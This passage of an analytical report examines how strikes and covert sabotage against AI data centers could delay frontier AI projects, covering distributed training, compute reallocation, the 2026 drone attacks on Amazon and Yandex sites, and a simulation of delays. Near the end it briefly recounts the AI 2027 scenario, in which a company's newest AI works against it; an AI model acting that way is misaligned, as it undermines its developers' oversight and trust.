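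China could also prolong an outage in America without a second attack, by delaying replacement parts. Harris and Harris found that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for transformers, generators and other electrical parts, and they expect China to supply its own projects first. A deliberate delay would be very hard to distinguish from one caused by ordinary demand.

A site whose owner has no spare parts could plausibly stay closed for six months, but that figure should not be taken as typical. It also does not measure how late the project finishes.

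### Training one model at several sites

A company can reduce its dependence on one campus by training a model across several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "distributed training" for cases where one organization coordinates distant sites. Decentralized training, in which separate parties contribute machines, is much harder.

In the simplest method of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites exchange and combine their changes after every step, as the chips within one data center do. Larger models require the sites to send more numbers, and distance adds a delay that extra fiber can't remove.

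Splitting a training run across data centers seems to slow it only slightly when a company's private lines connect them. Nvidia reports training a 340-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips in separate data centers at 96% scaling efficiency, even though signals between regions often take 20 milliseconds or more. If the missing 4% is all lost time, a run that would take 90 days at one site would take just under four days longer. Nvidia sells the equipment, so this is probably a favorable example, but other companies train this way too. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip industry, and did the same with Gemini 2.5. Meta has deployed training jobs across a few data centers that together house hundreds of thousands of chips, though a single job need not use them all.

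Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, about eight times the power of Colossus 2, spread over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. If the sites had equal compute, losing one would reduce the project's total by a little over 4%.

With this method, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a system for distant data centers whose chips don't have to stay almost perfectly synchronized. The system therefore needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures.

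### Training over the open internet

Ordinary internet connections are too slow to share a large model's changes after every training step. If the model has 671 billion parameters, like DeepSeek's V3, and the change to each one takes two bytes to send, each exchange is about 10.7 trillion bits. A typical home connection can upload around 60 million bits a second, so it would need about two days for each step, and a full run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training such a model this way would take 5,000 years.

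Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet by sharply reducing how much data the machines send. Leading companies train models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, so a frontier developer that lost its campuses could not continue training them on borrowed machines in homes and offices.

A project that spread its training beyond one campus would need other large data centers, and few companies have them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even if they combine several locations. They were discussing regulation, but their argument applies equally to sabotage. Dispersal doesn't hide a project from a rival, who has only about a dozen owners to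 watch.

### What a company gives up when it moves machines

A developer that loses a site can get spare capacity by taking machines from its own less urgent work or by obtaining them from somebody else.

OpenAI is the easiest case to calculate because it has disclosed more than its competitors. It had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If it split them equally between customers and research, in line with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and used a tenth of the research half for final runs, the share Denain and Wu found for 2024, then 870,000 went to customers, 87,000 to final runs and 783,000 to experiments and other research.

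Abilene had about 250,000 H100 equivalents at the time. If it stopped, OpenAI would presumably protect the final run, which would leave it three broad choices.

| Choice | Final runs | Experiments and other research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 87,000 | 783,000 | 870,000 |
| Protect customers | 87,000 | 533,000 (−32%) | 870,000 |
| Protect research | 87,000 | 783,000 | 620,000 (−29%) |
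| Split the loss equally | 87,000 | 658,000 (−16%) | 745,000 (−14%) |

If the site stayed closed for six months and OpenAI prioritized its customers, experiments would run at 68% of their planned rate. That would delay the research by a little under two months, assuming it depends entirely on compute. If OpenAI prioritized research instead, the delay would be only the time needed to move the work. Training of the current model could resume from a checkpoint if OpenAI had stored one elsewhere.

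In practice, a final run needs a large block of well-connected chips at one site or a few linked sites, and the machines that serve customers may be too scattered. OpenAI did have other sites large enough for a run of this size. Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft's Goodyear site and its Project Osmium site each had at least 150,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, although OpenAI shared the first two with Microsoft. But those machines were already in use, and moving a job takes engineers away from their other work.

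Each choice also causes problems later. Cutting the compute that serves OpenAI's roughly one billion users by 29% would mean slower answers or tighter limits, which could drive some users to competitors and reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. Cutting experiments would do little harm to a model already in its final training run, but it would delay the next model, which depends on what researchers learn now.

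Anthropic would have been in far more trouble if it had lost New Carlisle at the end of 2025. Without the site's 470,000 H100 equivalents, it would have had 720,000 left. According to Epoch AI, more than half of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, which implies that this work used at least 595,000 H100 equivalents. To protect all of it, Anthropic would have had to cut the computing it used to serve customers by roughly 79% or more. About a tenth of its total ran Claude inside the products of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a developer may be unable to move such machines to research. If Anthropic had instead cut everything equally for six months, its research would have fallen more than two months behind.

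It could have tried to rent a replacement. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 alone would have replaced almost two-thirds of the lost compute. The agreement shows that a company can rent very large amounts of compute in a single deal, but Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its compute bill for 2025. The deal also depended on SpaceXAI being willing to lease an entire data center. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight, and a company that had just lost its largest site would be in a poor position to bargain.

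Developers inside large companies have the easier option of taking chips from the company's other work. Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used slightly under half. Replacing all of New Albany's capacity would have taken about 11% of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that companies like Google also use AI chips to choose advertisements, improve their products and supply cloud customers. These uses earn money, but Google's managers could interrupt some of them without having to find a seller.

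### How dispersal changes the risk

Dispersal protects a project well against open strikes. An attacker can stop a one-campus project by disabling that campus. If the project is spread equally over ten sites, the attacker has to disable five of them to halve it, probably within a short time, and each strike makes retaliation more likely. The open attacks on data centers in 2026 show that such strikes are a real danger, but hitting one or two sites is much easier than hitting five on a rival's territory.

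Dispersing a project's compute can help or hurt against covert degradation, depending on whether damage spreads between sites. Suppose a saboteur has an independent 5% chance of getting into each site. If the saboteur can only shut down the sites it enters, the average loss is 5% of the project's compute whether there is one site or ten equal ones. Dispersal replaces a 5% chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a tenth.

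A silent fault is worse, because an error at one site can enter the whole model. The chance of such a fault is 5% with one site, 40% with ten, and 69% with 23, the number in Epoch AI's design. These figures assume that a small site is as well guarded as a big one. In practice, an owner with more sites has to divide its security staff among more gates and suppliers, and also protect the lines between sites.

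Having several sites gives engineers more ways to notice that something is wrong. They can run the same data through two sites and compare the results, much as ByteDance does with two halves of its training system. That would expose a fault at one site, but not a flaw in software that every site uses.

The most robust arrangement is probably a compromise in which a developer trains its most important model at one or two closely guarded sites and keeps enough suitable chips elsewhere to take over. Those chips could serve customers or run experiments in the meantime. There would then be few places where a hidden fault could enter the final run, and if the main site were struck, the developer would lose some revenue and perhaps face weeks of disruption. OpenAI's sites at the end of 2025 would have allowed this, if its engineers had prepared to move the training between them.

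Better security would also narrow the attacker's choices. Harris and Harris want security good enough to show who was responsible for an attack, so that the threat of retaliation is credible, though they don't think anyone can make a data center impenetrable. A saboteur who expects to be identified loses much of the reason for acting covertly.

China's compute is spread over many medium-sized sites, which already gives it some protection against open strikes. But it has much less spare capacity. A Chinese developer that lost its main site would have to compete for the rest of a small national supply or rent machines abroad, unless the government ordered other companies to share theirs.

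## Data centers destroyed openly in 2026

In 2026, drones wrecked working data centers in two wars. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March. In October, Ukraine attacked three Russian sites belonging to Yandex, the country's leading internet company. Both owners knew within hours what had happened, so they lost no time looking for a hidden fault. How quickly they recovered depended on whether they had copies of the data, undamaged sites elsewhere and a supply of new machines.

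Most news coverage was about lost service, such as failed payments and taxi apps that stopped working. There is much less evidence on whether the strikes also delayed AI models or drove away investment.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other organizations. It divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are data centers or groups of data centers with separate power supplies. An accident in one zone should leave the others running, so careful customers keep copies of their data in at least two zones.

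In early March, Iranian drones struck two AWS sites in the UAE, and another came down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The customers who lost service included businesses, financial institutions and government bodies (The National, 2026, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military.

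AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Within a day, Fortune (2026) reported progress at the UAE sites. But on 24 March, AWS confirmed that its Bahrain service was down after drone attacks and that it was helping customers move to other parts of the world (Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In April, a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline.

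On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that customers had permanently lost data and resources they had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The zones failed to protect customers because the drones damaged several sites at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual cloud backup methods broke down for this reason. Like ByteDance's small reserve of spare machines, the zones were meant for independent failures, but an attacker can choose to hit the main site and its backup in the same week.

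Most customers nevertheless got their operations running again in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to the AWS statement in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS didn't say how many customers recovered this way or how long the moves took. Customers who had kept all their data in Bahrain and couldn't copy it out in time lost it permanently.

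An AI developer can easily avoid that kind of loss. The parameters of a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger but still easy to store on another continent. Finding enough chips to continue training from that copy is much harder.

The strikes had little visible effect on Amazon's results. AWS took in $42.2 billion from April to June, a record pace, while its Bahrain region was offline. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, so it can afford to replace the three damaged sites once it considers the area safe enough.

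The slow recovery in Bahrain may therefore reflect the company's choice as much as technical limits. The head of security Harris and Harris interviewed guessed that a crippled AI data center would need at least six months to get back online, and Bahrain has already taken longer. But a company has little reason to rush new machines into a building that drones may hit again. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

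### Yandex's data centers in Russia

On the night of 7–8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire that closed one of Yandex's five data centers, at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. In *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that Yandex moved the site's work to its other data centers, which were operating normally, but warned that cloud customers might be unable to add capacity. A monitoring group measured the company's network connectivity at about 70% of its usual level.

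The following night drones hit Kaluga, Yandex's largest data center. Yandex told Meduza that the strike "completely disabled" several of its modules (*Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). Two nights later drones hit a third site, at Vladimir. Yandex had enough spare capacity to take over much of Sasovo's work, but the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir damaged sites that could have provided that capacity.

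The strikes disrupted ride-hailing, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming, as well as government agencies that used Yandex's systems. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports that by 29 October Yandex had restored "key features" but not every service. By 2 December it had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

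Customers therefore had the main services back within three weeks and nearly all their files within eight. Industry sources in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) said that replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months. Yandex evidently restored most of its service before it had all the new equipment.

### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

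Two of the damaged sites also housed the machines Yandex uses to train its language models. Sasovo had Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer that Russia has publicly disclosed, and Lyapunov, the third most powerful, while Vladimir had Galushkin.

A week after the first strike, four computing specialists expected severe damage. They feared that smoke had reached the electronics even where the fire had not, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), first published in the Russian-language outlet T-invariant. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined chips could take years. The article suggested that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

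On 26 October, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer locations and would resume training language models on them once they were back online. A source quoted in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) said the supercomputers can run separately, so Yandex does not have to house them together.

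Yandex's account is more likely to be right, because its staff had handled the equipment, while the specialists were reasoning from how the buildings worked. But outsiders haven't inspected the machines, and Yandex had reason to reassure investors, since it withdrew its financial forecasts three days later. It may also have called the machines "undamaged" even if they needed some cleaning and repairs.

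If so, the strikes delayed Yandex's AI work by weeks or months rather than years. When Yandex made its announcement, the two Sasovo machines had been out of use for at least 18 days and Galushkin for at least 15. Any training run on them was delayed by that long, plus the time it took to set up the new sites. Yandex accepted some of this delay when it took apart working supercomputers to protect them from another attack. Managers at Natanz had similarly shut down healthy centrifuges when they feared sabotage.

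The strikes could easily have caused years of delay. The supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip now well behind the newest models. American restrictions since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine prevent Yandex from ordering more A100s or anything better, so it would have to find scarce chips through intermediaries. Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity before the attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

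### Why the delays differed

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | three sites in March, a second Bahrain zone offline in April | three of five data centers in four nights |
| Service | Bahrain offline and UAE disrupted more than six months later; most customers running elsewhere | main features back in about three weeks |
| Data | some permanently lost | 99.99% of Disk files accessible after eight weeks |
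| Undamaged sites | many, on several continents | two |
| Replacement chips | Amazon can buy them or use its own | very hard to obtain legally |
| Known delay to AI models | none | at least 15–18 days on three supercomputers |

Amazon's local loss was more lasting than Yandex's, since a whole region is still closed and some data is permanently lost. But most of its customers could move to undamaged regions, and the company could replace the machines. Yandex apparently saved its most valuable equipment and nearly all its users' files, but the attacks disrupted much more of daily life because so many Russian services depended on a few buildings.

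Access to chips would have mattered even more if the supercomputers had burned. Amazon could have replaced the same number of A100s with newer chips from its own stock or next delivery, while Yandex might have spent years looking for replacements. The same strike could therefore delay a program by days at Amazon and by years at Yandex.

A Chinese developer would be somewhere between the two. It could buy Huawei's chips, but it couldn't count on replacing Nvidia chips that were destroyed. Yandex might struggle to get many Huawei chips while China itself is short of them. The same damage would therefore probably delay a Chinese project more than an American one.

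### How far the cases apply to a leading AI project

Neither attacker hit the main training site of a leading AI developer. AWS's Gulf sites mainly ran ordinary cloud services for customers in the region. Yandex trains its own models, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia trails the two leading countries in AI by up to three to five years. The council expected the Yandex strikes to have a minimal effect on the global AI race but to set back Russia's own AI work. It published the second forecast ten days before Yandex reported that the supercomputers had survived.

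A frontier project would probably find it harder to recover than AWS's customers did. A bank can run its database on a few rented servers in almost any region, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of well-connected chips that somebody else is usually using. However, a leading developer is better protected than Yandex because it has more sites and can buy new chips.

These attacks also took place in wartime, unlike a peacetime AI race. Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked Amazon. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years, and Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim the Yandex strikes but told reporters that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). Neither Iran nor Ukraine risked starting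 a war by hitting a data center, which would be the main risk for a state trying to stop a rival's AI project.

### Investment and new sites

In Russia, the financial damage is still hard to measure. Yandex's revenue for July to September rose 12% from a year earlier, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Yandex, veri merkezlerine saldırıların ardından finansal tahminlerini geri çekti* notes that the strikes came after that quarter ended. Yandex has withdrawn its financial forecasts and will consider publishing them again from the next quarter. Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. A strike on an unfinished site interrupts no service, but it could delay future computing power by as long as the rebuilding takes.

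The largest investment at risk is in the UAE, which is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American technology companies. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt site that will cost $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the site and showing a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war.

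Emirati officials are revising the campus plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. The project will probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and sites underground or inside mountains. Two of the sources expect the first phase to go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish whether the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

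The strikes don't seem to have driven investors away. In June, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported that speakers at a forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. This fits later news that the UAE is changing how it builds rather than canceling the project. But extra protection costs money, and insurance in the region has become more expensive.

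Even a long delay in Abu Dhabi would have little direct effect on OpenAI, one of the partners. The first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, equal only 3–4% of the power OpenAI is forecast to have at the end of the year. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, another partner, describes the finished first phase as a way to give Emirati agencies and companies access to AI models, so a delay would mostly affect service within the UAE. If construction stopped, the UAE would lose an investment, but the chips meant for the site could go to other data centers that had power ready, which might add some computing power for AI research elsewhere.

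The new plan should make the project harder to stop with one attack, just as Iran made its centrifuge work harder to bomb by moving it under a mountain. But Iranian drones have already reached the UAE, and AWS lost its whole Bahrain region even though it had spread its equipment over several zones. Sites a few dozen kilometers apart protect against a fire or a single strike, but the UAE would also need computing power in another country to protect against a neighbor with many drones.

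## A model of how long destroyed computing power delays AI

The strikes in the Gulf and Russia destroyed only a tiny share of the world's AI compute, so they can't show what would happen if a leading country lost half its chips or nearly all of them. A 2026 computer simulation estimates this for the United States and China, assuming open military strikes on compute. In the simulation, even very large attacks delay superintelligence by only about one to five years, and the longest delays require attacking early.

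### What goes into the simulation

The simulation starts with a target, the amount of effective compute a country needs to train a model of a given ability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency.

If a better training method gets the same performance from half as many calculations, software efficiency and effective compute both double. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* likewise measures software improvements by how much more compute would have produced the same gain with the old software.

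Next, the simulation forecasts how many chips the world will have and gives each country a share. China starts with about 14%, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack as American restrictions tighten. That starting share is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Part of the gap probably comes from smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

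The simulation calculates software progress using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, software improves faster when researchers have more compute, because they need it to run experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that design them. Destroying chips therefore slows software progress as well.

The simulation then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

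### Why growth replaces a one-time loss

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double it every six months, reaching 400 units after a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, assumes this growth rate, and OpenAI's compute grew about as fast in 2025.

An attack on the first day destroys 90 of the country's 100 units, but every new chip still arrives on schedule. The country receives another 300 units during the year, so it ends with 310, which is 22.5% less than the 400 it had planned.

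Better software shortens the delay further. According to RAND, an American research organization, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, software efficiency rises from 1 to about 2.83 in a year, so the country plans to reach 400 × 2.83, or about 1,130 units of effective compute. After the attack, it has about 880 units on the planned date and reaches 1,130 only 1.1 months late.

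### What each kind of loss does

In the simulation, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's current compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence. The country adds more compute each year than the year before, so new chips soon outnumber those destroyed.

In the simulation, the greatest delay from destroying chip production is almost ten times the greatest delay from destroying current compute. The simulation assumes that destroying the few leading chip and packaging factories would remove more than 90% of future compute for years. No accident at a fab has caused a loss close to that scale. This kind of attack also works best early, because by the time a country has worryingly powerful models, it has already installed most of the chips it needs.

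If the country loses both its current compute and its chip production, the maximum delay increases only slightly, but a late attack remains effective. The longest delays occur when the attacker also destroys 90% of new compute every month.

The same simple arithmetic as before reproduces this pattern. The table gives illustrative delays in months, not results from the simulation. It assumes that software keeps improving on schedule and that any cut in chip production takes effect at once.

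| Loss | Target due in 3 months | Target due in 12 months | Target due in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of current compute | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% of current compute | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 90% of chip production | 2.9 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| 90% of both | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 90% of both, then 90% of the remaining new chips | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

Destroying existing compute causes the longest delay when the target is close, while stopping production of new compute causes the longest delay when the target is far away. An attack on both leaves the country with a tenth of its planned compute at every date, so the delay is the same however far away the target is.

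These figures understate the delay, because the attacked country's software would not improve on schedule. If software research slows by the same percentage as compute falls short of the plan, losing 90% of current compute delays the 12-month target by 3.6 months instead of 1.1, and the 24-month target by 3.4 months instead of 0.3. The delay is almost as long for the later target because new chips replace the lost hardware but not the research it would have done. The true delay is probably shorter, since researchers would use the surviving chips for their most useful experiments.

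In the simulation, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, even with continued destruction. By then, AI is doing much of the research, and software improves so fast that the country needs far fewer chips to reach the target. An attack also can't undo improvements that researchers have already found.

An attacker who wants a delay of more than three years has to act earlier, when it has less evidence that the danger is real. The simulation's author also estimates that a strike would have to destroy several dozen sites, some on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Such a strike would be far larger than any of the attacks on data centers in 2026.

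The three-year limit is a problem for states that hope to delay superintelligence indefinitely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a hopeful version of MAIM in which the United States and China raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. If someone carried out the threat, a determined country would still build superintelligence a few years later, and it would have good reason to distrust the attacker.

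### Pooling the surviving compute

A government could respond to an attack by taking over the country's remaining chips and giving them to its leading AI project. In the simulation, the project receives 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and uses all of it for research. If the government does this in the same month as an attack on both current compute and chip production, it cancels nearly all of the delay.

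Pooling a country's compute helps so much because even the leading company owns only part of it and uses only part of that for research. Suppose the leader owns 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses half of them to serve customers, which leaves 10 for research.

| Share of the country's compute destroyed | Units left in the country | Leader's research without pooling | Leader's research with pooling |
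|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

With pooling, an attacker would have to destroy about 89% of the country's compute just to leave the leader with as much for research as it had before. Destroying 90% would still leave the leader with nine units, compared with its original 10.

The first row applies to an attack that stops chip production but leaves existing data centers alone. Pooling would then give the leader nine times as much research compute, equal to about 19 months of growth at the rate in the example. For this reason, an attack on chip production alone made superintelligence arrive sooner in some of the simulation's runs. The simulation's author warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, might frighten the US government into giving one laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

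The attack speeds up the leader only if the pooling wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fears that might lead one state to attack could also lead its rival to pool compute before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will do so anyway, building clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one of its labs can come close to American ones. A country that has already pooled its compute is a more promising target, because it can't pool the same compute again to replace what it loses.

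The simulation probably makes pooling look easier than it would be. The chips would be in many companies' buildings, and engineers would have to adapt their software to different kinds of hardware. Many of the chips would be too scattered to use in a single training run. Nine times the compute would also produce less than nine times the research, since the same people would have to find good uses for it. Pooling would also interrupt services that businesses and the government use. Still, a leader starting from 10 units would gain a great deal even if it received only half of what it gets in the simulation.

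### Would new chips keep arriving?

The simulation assumes that a country under attack continues its building program at any cost. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for data centers that an enemy might destroy, but thinks a government might step in. The attacks of 2026 offer some support for the assumption, because the UAE redesigned its AI campus without canceling it. But the UAE lost only two or three data centers, not most of its compute.

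The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main limit on how fast they can add compute. A country that lost most of its chips could still receive the deliveries it had already arranged, but it couldn't easily order extra chips to catch up, even if it had the money. The simulation's main result depends only on the planned deliveries, so the shortage doesn't undermine it.

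Delaying the planned deliveries would matter more. In the example, losing 90% of current compute makes the country 1.1 months late if new chips arrive on time and software stays on schedule. If the attack also pushes back every later delivery by three months, the country is 3.0 months late. Owners might delay deliveries themselves by stopping construction to add protection, or by moving transformers and cooling equipment from new sites to damaged ones.

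Electricity could cause the same problem, but the simulation leaves it out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled the finances of data centers and found that how soon a site gets power matters more to investors than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Owners therefore have a strong reason to reconnect quickly, but even chips that arrive on schedule don't help a project until they have power.

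### How much depends on software

The assumption about software is harder to test and may matter most. Forethought, a research group, points out that better software could make AI much more capable on existing chips. If so, a country might need only a small fraction of its chips to finish its AI project.

At the historical pace RAND reports, software progress alone would take about 27 months to make up for the loss of 90% of a country's chips. Redwood Research guesses in an essay that effective compute might grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company going as fast as it can. At that average rate, the tenfold gain needed to offset the loss would take two months. The same destruction could therefore delay the country by about two years or two months, depending on when it happens and how well automated research works.

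Both figures assume that research continues at full speed on a tenth of the chips, which it wouldn't. The millionfold estimate is also one researcher's guess about something that has never happened. The three-year limit could be too low if automated researchers need huge experiments, because an attack on their compute would then slow them far more, and it could be much too high if they can learn most of what they need from small experiments.

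Forecasts of when this acceleration will begin are also changing quickly. Within three months of publishing its model, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group shortened its forecasts again in November 2026. The first change was longer than many of the delays in the table above. An attacker that stopped chip production because it believed superintelligence was three years away might find that its rival already had enough chips to build it.

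### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation models chips but not staff. A project that lost experienced engineers, or whose staff could no longer travel or work together safely, would use its surviving chips less effectively. Mistrust could have a similar effect, and the security rules that follow an attack could delay a project almost as much as losing 90% of current compute does in the 12-month example.

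War would change the attacker's program too. If China attacked chip suppliers it shares with the United States, it would slow itself. If the United States then struck back at Chinese data centers, China could end up further behind. The simulation measures only the victim's delay, but an attacker in a race needs to know how much the gap between the two programs has changed.

Of the factors the model omits, lost staff, missing power and mistrust would lengthen the delay, while emergency funding or a greater willingness to take risks could shorten it. The one-to-five-year range is therefore a rough estimate of how long destroying compute would delay AI, and the actual delay could fall outside it.

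### What this means for covert sabotage

A covert operation would almost certainly destroy far less hardware than the strikes in the simulation, since nobody can secretly destroy half a country's data centers. If sabotage permanently disabled 5% of the country's compute, the 12-month target in the example would slip by about two days, or six days if software research slowed in proportion.

A single company can lose a much larger share of its compute. New Carlisle held about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Losing 40% would delay a company in the same example by two to seven weeks, if its new chips kept arriving and nobody lent it more. A government that considered the company important could shorten the delay by pooling compute, but it would then have to admit that something serious had happened.

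All these estimates are for chips that stop working. A silent fault destroys no chips, so counting lost hardware would put its effect at zero, even if it wasted weeks of work or led researchers to abandon a good method.

The simulation therefore sets no strict upper limit on what covert action can achieve. Its author expects some cyberattacks to succeed at first and later ones to be harder as companies isolate their most important systems, but leaves open whether the attacks would be enough to deter a rival. In spring 2026, SPAR's *Research Projects*, a list of supervised projects for new AI safety researchers, included a proposal by Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University to study how well sabotage of another country's AI development could work.

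## What a short delay is worth when AI research accelerates

When AI systems do much of the research, an AI project achieves more each month, so a one-month delay loses it more progress. A delay that would hardly matter today could then decide a race. But a saboteur would have less time to get into the project, and the target could use its AI to find and repair the damage.

### An imagined race in 2027

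*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about how superhuman AI might arrive, written as its authors' best guess after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. The story shows what one well-informed group of forecasters expected, but it is not evidence that sabotage works or fails.

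In the story, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese one called DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China begins gathering its chips and best researchers at a heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The American president retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then the site holds 40% of China's AI compute and has no outside network connections, and the attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage". That wording does not rule out slower damage, which is the kind a silent fault does. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

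The theft changes the race far more than the sabotage does. Agent-2 can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and DeepCent now has it too. But DeepCent has too few chips to keep up, and by August it is two months behind and the gap is growing. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan military strikes on Chinese data centers as a last resort. It also considers giving OpenBrain other American companies' data centers, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

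In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect by October that its newest AI is working against the company, and they want to stop using it. A pause would give up a two-month lead unless the government negotiates a last-minute treaty or sabotages the Chinese project, and sabotage would probably take military strikes. Officials consider both options extreme. AI 2027 therefore assumes that covert sabotage would be of little use against a hardened project by the time America most wanted a delay.

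### How much AI is speeding up research

*AI 2027* measures acceleration with a "progress multiplier". If a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without, the multiplier is three. It attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. Since AI research doesn't make chips arrive sooner, a multiplier of ten speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

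Real progress has also accelerated. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

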